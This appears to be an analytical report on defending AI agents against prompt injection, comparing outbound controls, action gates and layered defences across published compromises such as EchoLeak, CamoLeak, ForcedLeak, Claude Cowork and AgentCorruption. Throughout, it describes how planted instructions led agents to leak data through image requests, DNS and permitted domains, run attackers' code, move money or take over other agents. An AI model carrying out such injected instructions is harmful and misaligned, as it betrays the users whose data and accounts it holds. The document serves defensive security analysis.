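A permitted destination is safe only if outsiders can neither control it nor read what arrives there. The expired Salesforce domain failed the first condition. Google's forms service and Anthropic's developer service failed the second, because any customer could collect data there even though the companies controlled the services. A domain's reputation doesn't help with this, since the most reputable sites are often ones where millions of strangers have accounts.

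The Claude Cowork case shows that the second condition can be hard to meet. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own, and has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The attacker placed a file in the user's work folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist.

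Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes it as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain permits everything anyone can do there, and allowing Anthropic's own service had permitted uploads to any customer's account. The company could not remove the domain, so it added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's. Anthropic also notes that its well-tested standard isolation software held, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed.

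The agent's job determines how practical the two conditions are. An agent that sorts a company's invoices may need to reach only three or four internal systems, and someone can examine what each one allows. A research assistant can't work that way, because nearly every site it visits belongs to an outsider who can read the site's logs. Its developer has to either control what each request contains, as OpenAI does by checking exact addresses, or serve stored copies of pages, as in Lockdown Mode.

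### Harm that needs no way out

Outbound controls don't prevent harmful changes. Cowork's virtual machine limits what the agent can reach, but Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage files in the folder the user has shared. The company offers a setting that controls tool calls, letting the agent read and write files there but not delete them.

Outbound controls allow payments because the agent needs the payment system to do its work. The O'Reilly article describes a hypothetical purchasing agent tricked into approving a $1.2 million invoice. The destination is legitimate and the request contains no stolen data. A rule capping each invoice at $50,000 would stop the payment, but only because it checks the action itself.

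A coding agent without network access can still write a security flaw into a program, and the flaw does harm after a developer accepts the change and runs the code elsewhere. OpenAI lists added malware and vulnerabilities among the risks of giving Codex internet access, and tells developers to review its work. Anthropic is also concerned about instructions that end up in an agent's stored memory, because the agent reloads them every time it starts.

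Data can also reach the wrong people without leaving the company. If an injected instruction leads an agent to post a salary file in a channel that all staff can read, every request stays on an approved internal system. Preventing this kind of leak requires information-flow control, such as the confidentiality labels in FIDES.

Supporters of outbound control can concede all of this and reply that attackers try to steal data more often than anything else. OpenAI says the attacks it sees people develop against ChatGPT are most often designed to send secrets from a conversation to a third party, though it gives no figures. Brodt and colleagues also list data theft among the final goals of the attacks they studied. Microsoft adds that theft is a risk for almost any assistant with access to private data, whereas the harmful actions available to an attacker depend on the application. For an assistant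 that only reads and answers, blocking outbound data therefore removes most of what an attacker could gain, leaving mainly false or misleading answers.

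## The case for a defence at every link

Each of the three positions so far leaves a gap. Even a well-trained model follows some injected instructions, a check on tool calls may miss the harm in a permitted call, and blocking data from leaving the system doesn't protect the files inside it. Many security engineers therefore want a control at every link, so that a later control can stop an attack that gets past an earlier one.

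### The 2011 kill chain

This advice is older than AI agents. US military planners used the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the term to attacks on computer networks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. Their chain has seven phases: the intruder researches the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a weakness to run code, installs a backdoor, opens a channel for remote commands, and then steals or damages data.

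Both sides of the dispute over AI agents can quote this paper. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", which supports relying on one strong control. But they also told defenders to tabulate the controls available in each phase, and added that "completeness equates to resiliency". The two statements are consistent because Hutchins and colleagues had in mind an intruder who keeps coming back. One control is enough to stop one attempt, but the defender can't know which control the next attempt will get past.

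In the paper's example, an intruder sent Lockheed employees three malicious emails in March 2009. The third exploited a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor Lockheed knew about, so no patch could have stopped it. Lockheed still blocked the email on delivery because it recognised the intermediate address from the second email and the backdoor from both earlier ones.

An intruder who faces defences in every phase of an attack has to change every phase, which Hutchins and colleagues expected to take a lot of work. Someone attacking an AI agent has less work to do, at least at the entry, because rewording an injection takes almost no effort. Finding a new way to get data out is probably harder.

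Lockheed itself put more effort into some defences than others. In Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack*, company representative Adegbite explained that it works out what intruders are after and cuts off their access to it. "I can still defend the doors," Adegbite said, but the company would not put all its effort there. One of its layers blocked even logged-in users from information they had no valid reason to see.

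### The promptware kill chain

In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues adapted the kill chain to AI applications. They call malware that takes the form of a prompt "promptware", and they divide an attack into seven stages:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's instructions enter the model's context through prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model to do something that its training or its developer told it to refuse.
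3. **Reconnaissance:** the instructions use the model to find out which files, tools and services it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions outlast the session, either in the agent's memory or in a document or email that it will retrieve again.
5. **Command and control:** the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
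7. **Actions on objective:** the agent leaks data, spends money, runs the attacker's code or does some other harm.

Brodt and colleagues think that defences against injection alone are too narrow. The comparison with SQL injection suggests that an accurate enough filter could fix the flaw, and draws attention away from what happens after an injection succeeds. Suppose an email makes an assistant copy the attacker's instructions into every message it drafts. If the filter misses that email, the victim's correspondents are exposed too, and the instructions stay in the archive, where the assistant's next search could find them. In an article for Lawfare the following month, they advised defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to break the chain at a later step.

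However, an attack doesn't need all seven stages. An attacker who already knows the product can skip reconnaissance, and one who wants a single file can skip persistence, command and control, and lateral movement. Even the jailbreak is unnecessary if the model would carry out the same request for its user. Controls on these optional stages limit how long an attack lasts and how far it spreads, but they can't be relied on to prevent the first theft.

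Brodt and colleagues also reviewed 21 kinds of countermeasure and concluded that researchers have focused on the first two stages, initial access and privilege escalation, and paid much less attention to the rest. The imbalance is more in research effort than in the number of kinds. The review groups three kinds under initial access and five under privilege escalation, while three act on lateral movement, three on command and control, seven on the final actions, and none on reconnaissance. The gap at reconnaissance is less serious than it sounds because attackers can often skip that stage, and an agent with few permissions gives them little to discover.

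### Multiplying the layers

The appeal of layers is partly arithmetical. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, each of which stops 90% of attempts. If $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the events that each layer misses the attack, the chance that all three miss it is

$$P = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2).$$

If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and their failures are independent, an attempt has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance of getting past all three. If the layers all fail on the same attempts, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

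In many real stacks, the layers' failures partly overlap. If each of three layers blocks 90% of attempts when tested alone, but the second misses half of what the first missed and the third misses half of what remains, 2.5% of attempts succeed. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently.

Even fully independent defences may not be enough against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2.5% per attempt, the attacker needs only about 40 attempts for the same chance, and at 10%, about 10.

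### Failing on attempts and failing on routes

This arithmetic suits probabilistic controls, which fail on some attempts, but not deterministic ones, which fail every time on certain routes. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce's policy would have blocked every image request to an unlisted domain but allowed every one to the expired domain still on its allowlist. Saying that such a control stops 90% of attacks would be misleading, because the attacker can choose a route it allows.

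An attacker can get past a probabilistic control by retrying, so the defender needs to limit and detect attempts. Retrying doesn't work against a deterministic control, so the attacker has to find a gap, which then works every time until someone closes it.

Rules and a model's resistance to injections each make up for some of the other's weakness. To beat both, an attacker needs a route that the rules leave open and an injection that the model will follow along it. If the model rarely follows injections, the search for a gap is slower and easier to notice. When the model does follow one, the rules limit what the attacker gains.

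Deterministic controls can also fail together. If an application's image filter and its network proxy use the same allowlist, one bad entry lets an attacker past both.

Multiplying the separate failure rates of Copilot's three defences would have been a poor way to estimate the risk of EchoLeak, because the researchers had designed one email to get past all three. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that every defence misses, so even a few such inputs can be enough.

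### Why similar layers add less

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much the failures of different checks overlap. Yang gave five checks the same 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, 1.4% of the actions would have got past both, which is close to the 1.3% that did. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their failures were independent, but they missed 5.2%.

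Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n=\frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer missed and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, $\ln 0.052/\ln 0.105$ is about 1.3, so adding the second judge was worth about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge came to about 2.1 layers.

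In these figures, an action counts as caught if a check referred it to a human. Yang also counted referrals as misses, to cover systems where no human is available to review them. Any two judges were then worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rules with a single judge missed 7 to 14. When referrals count as catches, the four judges missed 5 and the rules with one judge missed 2 to 10. That comparison is less clear because one judge referred far more actions than the others.

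Using judges from different suppliers helped little. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of seven jailbreak safeguards, suggests one reason. Case difficulty explained 71% to 83% of the association between the safeguards' failures. Yang's estimates of the same effect are lower and less certain, at 32% to 62% depending on the method. If a case is hard for any model that judges an action by its meaning, another such model is likely to miss it too, but different cases are hard for a text-matching rule.

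All of Yang's checks act on the tool call, so layers can differ usefully without being at different links. Conversely, a developer could build a defence in depth by putting a similar classifier at every link, and all the layers could miss the same attacks.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of combinations of 13 defences on AgentDojo. Pairs of defences that only filtered or altered text let through 7.1% of attacks on average. Pairs that combined such a defence with a limit on tools or a check on actions let through 1.7%.

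A layer can fail independently and still be weak. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of cases about cloud systems, which they had not been written for. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's misses across all the cases by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that any three of the judges had all missed, so they did not improve a stack with three judges. Yang also warns that the tests did not establish full independence and included no adaptive attacker.

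### Four controls in a system of six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that four controls reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%, which seems to show that layering works very well. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, rather than in the main programme.

The experiment used a system of six cooperating agents that analyse financial documents, and tested 14 types of attack on it, with 50 versions of each. Four controls were tested as defences. The first signs messages between agents and records who contributed to them. The second, a sanitiser at each agent's boundary, checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions in them. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires, and the fourth watches for unusual patterns of communication. For each type of attack,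 the table compares the most effective single control with all four together.

| Where the attack enters | Before | Best single control | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 8.4% (sanitiser) | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 9.5% (sanitiser) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| The coordinating agent's decisions | 28% | 4.5% (monitoring) | 3.4% |

The combined figure of 4.2% for the full stack is slightly inconsistent, because weighting the four categories in the way that produces the original 31.2% gives about 3.2%. The reduction is large either way.

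One control accounted for most of the protection in each category, but that control varied between categories. Signing made no difference to attacks through tool results, and the sanitiser made none to attacks through messages between agents. Much of the benefit therefore came from covering different paths, as in a cut set made up of several controls. The controls also backed one another up to some extent, since in three categories the full stack let through roughly half as many attacks as the best single control.

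Paul and Nandy revised their attacks to get past the instructions that told the agents to reject unauthorised requests, then used a fixed set to test the four controls. They did not adapt the attacks to beat the signatures or the sanitiser. Their slides include a success rate of more than 85% for adaptive attackers, but that figure comes from another team's review of other defences.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all from 2024, so the starting rate may be higher than a current system's. Paul and Nandy report the delay that the controls added and the sanitiser's false alarms, but not how many legitimate tasks the agents still completed. The result for signing also needs more explanation, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent can presumably still sign. The receiving agent would have to use the record of contributors to recognise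 suspect contents.

Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to complete defence stacks, with 100 attempts against each. One stack had two layers, which marked where outside text began and ended and limited the available tools. Another had four, which marked outside text, cleaned tool results in two different ways and checked proposed tool calls. Fixed attacks had succeeded 0.4% of the time against the first and never against the second. Tailored attacks succeeded 8% of the time against both, so the four-layer stack showed no advantage against them, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differed between the stacks.

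### What extra layers can break

People who favour one strong control object that each new layer adds complexity. The four-layer stack illustrates the problem. It completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 31 for the two-layer stack and 32 for the undefended agent. Its perfect score against fixed attacks is therefore little evidence that its defences work, since an agent that fails at most tasks is also likely to fail at an attacker's.

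Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences that each worked on their own. In a related test, one defence attached its marker to a file's number, and the file tool could no longer find the file. In another, the marker made a short title long enough for the next defence to inspect, and that defence misclassified the word "Help" as an instruction and deleted it.

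Better engineering can recover some of the task completion lost when defences are stacked. When Chen and colleagues preserved the information that one layer had been destroying, the four-layer stack's completion rate rose from 5% to 35%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. They also wrote rules for combining defences and gave them to an AI coding agent. On six stacks not used to develop the rules, the agent's repairs brought task completion to 100% with the rules and 85% without them.

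Other faults are harder to notice. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test of four defences for an agent's memory. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, the component that ranks memories lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because it crashed, but they warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. In the study of seven jailbreak safeguards, four barely changed the model's answers to adversarial prompts. The researchers discovered this only because they had also scored the model with no safeguards, and a company that only counts its defences might never make that comparison.

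Adding easy layers of defence may also lead a company to postpone stronger ones. Brodt and colleagues rate only three of 21 kinds of countermeasure as able to prevent an attack outright: separating instructions from data, running actions in a sandbox, and enforcing sufficiently strict policies. The first two need major engineering work and restrict what the product can do. Filtering input and marking outside text take little work and leave the product's features intact, but they only make an attack less likely. A company could add several filters in the time it takes to plan a sandbox, and each filter might make the sandbox seem less urgent. This account is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

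### When each side is right

A single control can be enough when the attacker has only one goal worth pursuing and every route to it passes through a point where ordinary software can block the attack. For example, an assistant might search a company's files and display its answers as plain text to the person who asked. If it has no network access and no tools that send or change anything, this isolation is the control that prevents theft. Adding another classifier would mainly block more legitimate documents, so the company would do better to check that the isolation works.

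That argument fails for a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails, holds confidential prices and makes payments. The agent needs at least two controls, because blocking the channels through which data can leave would protect only the prices, and a spending limit would protect only the money.

Layers also help when a control might have an undiscovered gap, as the documented sandbox did in one of the ReLeak chains. The backup should not depend on the control it backs up. For example, a rule that keeps credentials out of the sandbox still protects them if the sandbox leaks, but a second setting in the same sandbox may not.

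A second layer can also show that the first has failed. Hutchins and colleagues advised defenders who detect an attack in one phase to assume that the earlier phases succeeded, and to work backwards through them. If a proxy blocks an agent's request to an unknown server, the agent may have made an innocent mistake, or it may already have followed an instruction planted in an email. In that case, someone who reads the proxy's log can find the email and remove it before the agent reads it again.

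## Which links failed in published compromises

The case for each control rests partly on guesses about what attackers do. Defenders can check those guesses against published compromises, because a good account shows how the attacker's instructions got in, what access the agent used and how the harm came about. If most real chains depended on the same link, defenders could start by breaking that one.

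### Thirty-six incidents and studies

Brodt and colleagues list 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and mark which of their seven kill-chain stages each one went through. The table below sorts the cases by what the attacker achieved.

| Attacker's goal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaves the system | 2 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| The attacker's code runs | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
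| Another unwanted action | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |

Four of the 20 thefts also involved fraud, spam or phishing. The "Other" category covers misleading or harmful answers and two attacks designed mainly to spread.

Data theft is therefore the most common goal, as supporters of outbound controls say. But in 11 cases, nearly a third, the harm came from code or some other action, and blocking all outbound channels would not reliably have prevented it. One team got GitHub Copilot to insert backdoors that passed human code review.

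Brodt and colleagues report in their abstract that at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages, but in their introduction they put the number at at least 15. Their table lists 22 such attacks, seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025 onward, so the introduction's figure matches the later period alone.

Every attack had an entry and a final action, by definition. The stages in between were much less regular:

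| Stage | Cases, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 33 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |

Nearly all the chains carry the label "privilege escalation", but it covers very different things. In EchoLeak it refers to Copilot automatically mixing outside email with internal files, which is how the product normally worked. Persistence is also a loose category. In nine of the 17 cases it means only that the planted text sat in a mailbox or document store until the agent retrieved it. Without those nine, the number of attacks with four or more stages drops from 22 to 17.

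In every entry, the model read something an attacker wrote, but the entries have little else in common. Attackers used web pages, emails, calendar invitations, a sales form, source code, and a file of instructions for the agent. In at least four cases, they typed directly to the model. A filter on only one kind of input would have missed most of these attacks.

The table doesn't show how the data got out or what the vendor changed afterwards. A defender needs both details to choose a control, and the individual disclosures include them for some of the cases.

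### Theft through an image

In June 2024, Willison reported in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub's coding assistant could leak data through images, and listed five earlier products with the same flaw: ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM. GitHub fixed it by blocking images from untrusted domains.

A year later, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a chain in Copilot Chat that got past a restriction of this kind. An attacker put instructions in the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a program), in a comment that GitHub hides from readers but Copilot read. According to Dataconomy (2025), the attack began when a developer with access to private code asked Copilot a question. Copilot then looked for secrets in that code and sent them out through image requests, which the content security policy allowed because they went through GitHub's own image service.

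Mayraz obtained cloud access keys and descriptions of unpatched vulnerabilities this way, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* says that GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. MintMCP, a vendor of agent security tools, dates the fix to 14 August 2025 and calls it blunt because users lost a useful feature. But GitHub no longer had to decide which image addresses were safe.

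Mayraz could also control Copilot's answers to other users, for example by making it suggest malicious code. The fix, turning off images, stopped the theft but not the injection that made this control possible.

GeminiJack, which the security company Noma found in Google's Gemini Enterprise, also used an image to send data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* says attackers could plant the instructions in ordinary Gmail, Calendar or Docs content. The targeted company's data left when an employee's browser tried to load the image from the attacker's domain. Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that detecting such attacks requires inspecting every source that feeds the agent's context. That advice on detection concerns the start of the chain, whereas in its account of ForcedLeak, Noma called a gap at the end of the chain, in the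 outbound policy, essential.

The SearchLeak chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot shows the dependence between links most clearly, because Taler explains what would have happened without each one:

1. The victim clicked a link to a real Microsoft page, and Copilot treated text in the link as a request from the user.
2. Copilot searched the victim's mail and put what it found in an image address.
3. The browser requested the image while Copilot was still writing, before Microsoft's filter had made the answer safe.
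4. The request went to Bing, which the page's policy allowed, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker's address.

Microsoft could have broken the chain at any of three points with an ordinary software fix, without making the model better at recognising an attack. If Copilot had not run the text in the link, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. If the filter had acted in time, the browser would not have requested the image. If Bing had restricted which addresses it contacted, the policy would have blocked the theft.

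### Commands that seem to come from the user

In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions reached Copilot in the place where the user's own request belongs, not in a stranger's email as in EchoLeak. A model trained to rank the user above outside content would therefore have had no basis for treating them as untrusted.

Several attacks disclosed in 2026 also started with a link. Microsoft fixed one of the flaws, Reprompt, in January. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that one click was enough to start the data theft, which continued after the victim closed the chat. In August Microsoft patched CoSnitch, which breached.company describes as a chain of three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Opening a link ran the attacker's request without confirmation, and the chain could take data from the victim's connected Gmail, Google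 Drive and Calendar accounts. The same month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that a single link could make Atlassian's assistant Rovo send out company data.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a related problem that required no planted text. The extension offers built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that it did not check whether a click was genuine, so another extension in the same browser could fake one and start tasks that could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The article covers four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July, and its headline attributes all four to one flaw. In this case, though, the model did what the extension asked, and the extension lacked a conventional check on where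 the request came from.

Anthropic had restricted the extension in May, after an earlier disclosure. According to The Hacker News (2026), outside callers could then only choose from a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the change did not limit who could make these requests. TechRadar reports that Manifold Security told Anthropic about the remaining flaw on 21 May and found it still there in the version released on 7 July. By default, users still had to approve a faked task, but those who had chosen to let Claude act without asking did not have this protection.

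### Actions and borrowed authority

Stolen data isn't the main harm in some of the best-known cases. In August 2025 researchers showed that text planted in source code, a bug report or a web page could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's commands on a developer's computer. Brodt and colleagues report that the chain got past a control on the agent's actions and left something in place after the session ended.

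*Invitation Is All You Need*, a study from the same month, used calendar invitations to attack Google's assistant. The attacks made the assistant operate smart-home devices and secretly film the user through Zoom. The harmful request came in a later turn, after the assistant had read the invitation. A defence that fixes the agent's plan for a single request would therefore have to cover later requests too.

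Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 a person posing as an administrator persuaded it to transfer $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial loss from promptware, but the money was the prize in a public game where players competed to talk the agent into releasing it. The case still shows that an attacker can talk a model into making a payment when the model's judgement is the only safeguard.

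The most serious recent case of excessive authority is AgentCorruption, which Zenity Labs found in Amazon's platform for company AI agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), which summarises a report by The Decoder, describes three steps:

1. A prompt led one publicly accessible agent to fetch the temporary credentials of the machine it ran on.
2. The credentials left the agent, and the researchers used them from outside.
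3. The agent's default role let whoever held the credentials read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region.

The researchers could read private conversations, copy source code and alter other agents' memories. A narrower default role would not have prevented the injection, but it would have confined the damage to one agent. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* a similar weakness in Google's AI platform, where one compromised agent could take over all the others in a project.

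### Twelve cases side by side

The following table includes these cases along with Slack AI, EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and Claude Cowork. The rows on Slack AI, Freysa, Copilot code execution and the calendar invitation are based on Brodt and colleagues' table. That table doesn't list fixes, and ClawBeat mentions none for AgentCorruption, so those cells have a dash.

| Case | Entry | Authority used | Exit or harm | What the vendor changed |
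|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Message in a public channel | Access to private channels | Private messages leave | – |
| Freysa, 2024 | Direct message | Control of a wallet | $47,000 transferred | – |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Employee's mail and files | Image, through a permitted Microsoft domain | Removes certain links and images |
| CamoLeak, 2025 | Hidden comment | Developer's private code | Image, through GitHub's image service | Turned off images in the chat |
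| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Sales form | Customer records | Image, through an expired domain | Took back the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses |
| Copilot code execution, 2025 | Code, bug report or web page | Developer's computer | Attacker's code runs | – |
| Calendar invitation, 2025 | Calendar invitation | Home devices and apps | Devices operated, user filmed | – |
| GeminiJack, 2025 | Document, calendar entry or email | Company mail and documents | Image, from the attacker's domain | Fixed, details undisclosed |
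| Claude Cowork, 2026 | File in the work folder | User's shared files | Upload to another account at a permitted service | Proxy accepts only the session's own token |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Link containing a request | User's mail, calendar and files | Image, through Bing | Patched |
| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | Another browser extension | User's Gmail, Docs and Calendar | Private data read on an outsider's command | Limited outside callers to fixed tasks; flaw remained in July |
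| AgentCorruption, 2026 | Prompt to a public agent | Role covering all agents in the account | Conversations, code and credentials taken | – |

No column has the same entry in all twelve rows. The most common link is the image request, which appears in five.

### Which controls would have stopped them

A cut-set count needs a definite list of controls. The five below are idealised, meaning that each one works perfectly within its scope:

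- **Resistant model:** the model never follows instructions in outside content.
- **Image block:** the application loads no images from addresses in the agent's answers.
- **Outbound control:** the agent and its application send no private data anywhere an outsider can read it. This includes everything the image block does.
- **Action gate:** ordinary software refuses to run code, operate devices, move money or use cloud credentials unless the user or owner has authorised it.
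- **Command check:** the agent accepts a command as the user's only after confirming that the user gave it.

| Control | Cases it would have stopped | Count, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant model | Slack AI, EchoLeak, CamoLeak, ForcedLeak, Copilot code execution, calendar invitation, GeminiJack, Cowork | 8 |
| Outbound control | Slack AI, EchoLeak, CamoLeak, ForcedLeak, GeminiJack, Cowork, SearchLeak | 7 |
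| Image block | EchoLeak, CamoLeak, ForcedLeak, GeminiJack, SearchLeak | 5 |
| Action gate | Freysa, Copilot code execution, calendar invitation, AgentCorruption | 4 |
| Command check | SearchLeak, Claude for Chrome | 2 |

A model that resists injected instructions would have stopped one more compromise than any other control on the list, but it is the only one that nobody knows how to build. It would not have stopped SearchLeak or Claude for Chrome, where the command seemed to come from the user, or Freysa or AgentCorruption, where the attacker apparently addressed the agent directly.

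The next table gives the number of cases that each pair would have stopped.

| | Outbound control | Image block | Action gate | Command check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resistant model** | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| **Outbound control** | | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| **Image block** | | | 9 | 6 |
| **Action gate** | | | | 6 |

Together, the outbound control and the action gate stop 11 of the 12 compromises, more than any other pair. They stop so many because their cases don't overlap: the outbound control handles the thefts and the action gate handles the other harms, as the rendering control and policy gate did for the invented agent. Both can also run in ordinary software. They miss only the Claude for Chrome case, which the command check would stop. Combining a resistant model, an action gate and a command check would also stop all 12.

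Some of these classifications are debatable. The outbound control might have kept AgentCorruption's credentials inside the agent, which would bring the control's total to eight, the same as the resistant model's. But the attacker was probably the person the agent was talking to, so the credentials could have left in an ordinary reply. The action gate might also have stopped Cowork's upload, although Cowork runs code as part of its normal work, and the upload went to a service it needs. The best pair stops 11 either way. A gate that also limited what the agent could read would stop more compromises by itself. In ForcedLeak, for instance, the employee asked about one sales lead and the agent looked up others.

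The choice of cases matters more. Freysa, Claude for Chrome and AgentCorruption do not clearly involve instructions hidden in outside content, and leaving them out reduces the list to nine. The outbound control and the action gate together stop all nine, but so does a resistant model paired with any one of an image block, an outbound control or a command check. The advantage of the leading pair is then that it can be built.

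The 36 cases allow a rougher comparison. An outbound control that stopped every theft and an action gate that stopped every case of code execution or other unwanted action would together cover at most 31. The number could be lower because four of the thefts also did other harm, and a gate might well have approved the backdoors that human reviewers missed. A resistant model would cover about the same number. The exceptions are four cases in which the attacker typed to the model directly, and Reprompt, in which the text arrived as the user's request. Coverage in this larger sample therefore gives no strong reason to prefer either the two controls or a resistant model.

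### Controls that were already there

An outbound control would have stopped seven cases, but only if its list of permitted destinations was correct. In five of those cases (EchoLeak, CamoLeak, ForcedLeak, SearchLeak and Claude Cowork), the product already had an outbound control, and the data left through a destination that the vendor had permitted.

In CamoLeak, SearchLeak and EchoLeak, a permitted service relayed other people's requests. Taler advises companies to treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to leak. An engineer can check a list of permitted domains for this one entry at a time, but nobody can check a model's possible responses to every email that way.

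A control that doesn't rely on a list avoids the problem. GitHub blocked untrusted image domains in 2024, then turned images off in 2025, which closed Mayraz's route and any similar one. An application that doesn't need images has good reason to turn them off before an attacker exploits them.

The same caution applies to published failures of the other controls. EchoLeak got past a classifier at the entry, the Copilot code-execution chain got past a control on actions, and Anthropic's first restriction on outside callers left Claude for Chrome exposed. These cases can't show how often each kind of control works, because nobody publishes the attacks that a filter stopped.

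The known vendor fixes show a clearer pattern. The table details four fixes for attacks that used planted text, and all four restrict what the application displays or where data can go. This fits Willison's observation that vendors tend to block the exit and leave the model unchanged, although they may also have retrained their models without announcing it. Microsoft also reportedly added a control at the entry point by letting customers exclude outside messages from some answers. Google has not disclosed how it fixed GeminiJack, according to SC Media, so outsiders can't tell which link it repaired.

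Fixes also took very different lengths of time. Salesforce blocked ForcedLeak's exfiltration route in six weeks, GitHub fixed CamoLeak in about two months, and Google fixed GeminiJack in about five. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis, where Taler works, reported it in December 2025. Deleting an entry from a list or switching off a feature is presumably quicker than changing how an assistant handles links, but the disclosures contain too little detail to confirm that this explains the difference.

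### When the attacker has another route

"Would have stopped" assumes that an attacker who met the control would have given up. The history of these products suggests otherwise.

Salesforce restricted the addresses in its agents' output after ForcedLeak. On 25 September 2026, exactly a year after Noma published that chain, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported new flaws called SalesBleed. Injected instructions again exposed customer records, but the data left through DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup can carry data in the requested name, and it happens whether or not the application displays an image.

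Several published exploit chains have compromised Microsoft's Copilot. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the three ReLeak chains used images, while the other two ReLeak chains used a saved file and a leaky sandbox. Tenable has demonstrated data theft from Google's Gemini through its browsing tool. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click theft in which Jira tickets and Confluence documents reached an attacker's log despite a company-wide restriction on web search.

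Counting CoSnitch and RovoBlast, there are eight further chains outside the table of twelve: three from ReLeak, two against Rovo, and one each from SalesBleed, CoSnitch and Tenable's work on Gemini. All eight stole data, and an outbound control that covered every exit would have stopped them all. An image block would have stopped some at most, not all of them. Only five of the eight have a clearly reported exit, and one of those five was an image. In the original table, images were used in five of the seven thefts that the outbound control would have stopped.

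Blocking images takes little effort and stops several known attacks, but it may not last as a defence. As vendors close that route for sending data out, researchers find others, and attackers can do the same. A defender who closes routes one at a time has to anticipate each one. If the defender instead denies all outbound requests by default and permits a few, DNS lookups and sandbox traffic fail unless someone has allowed them.

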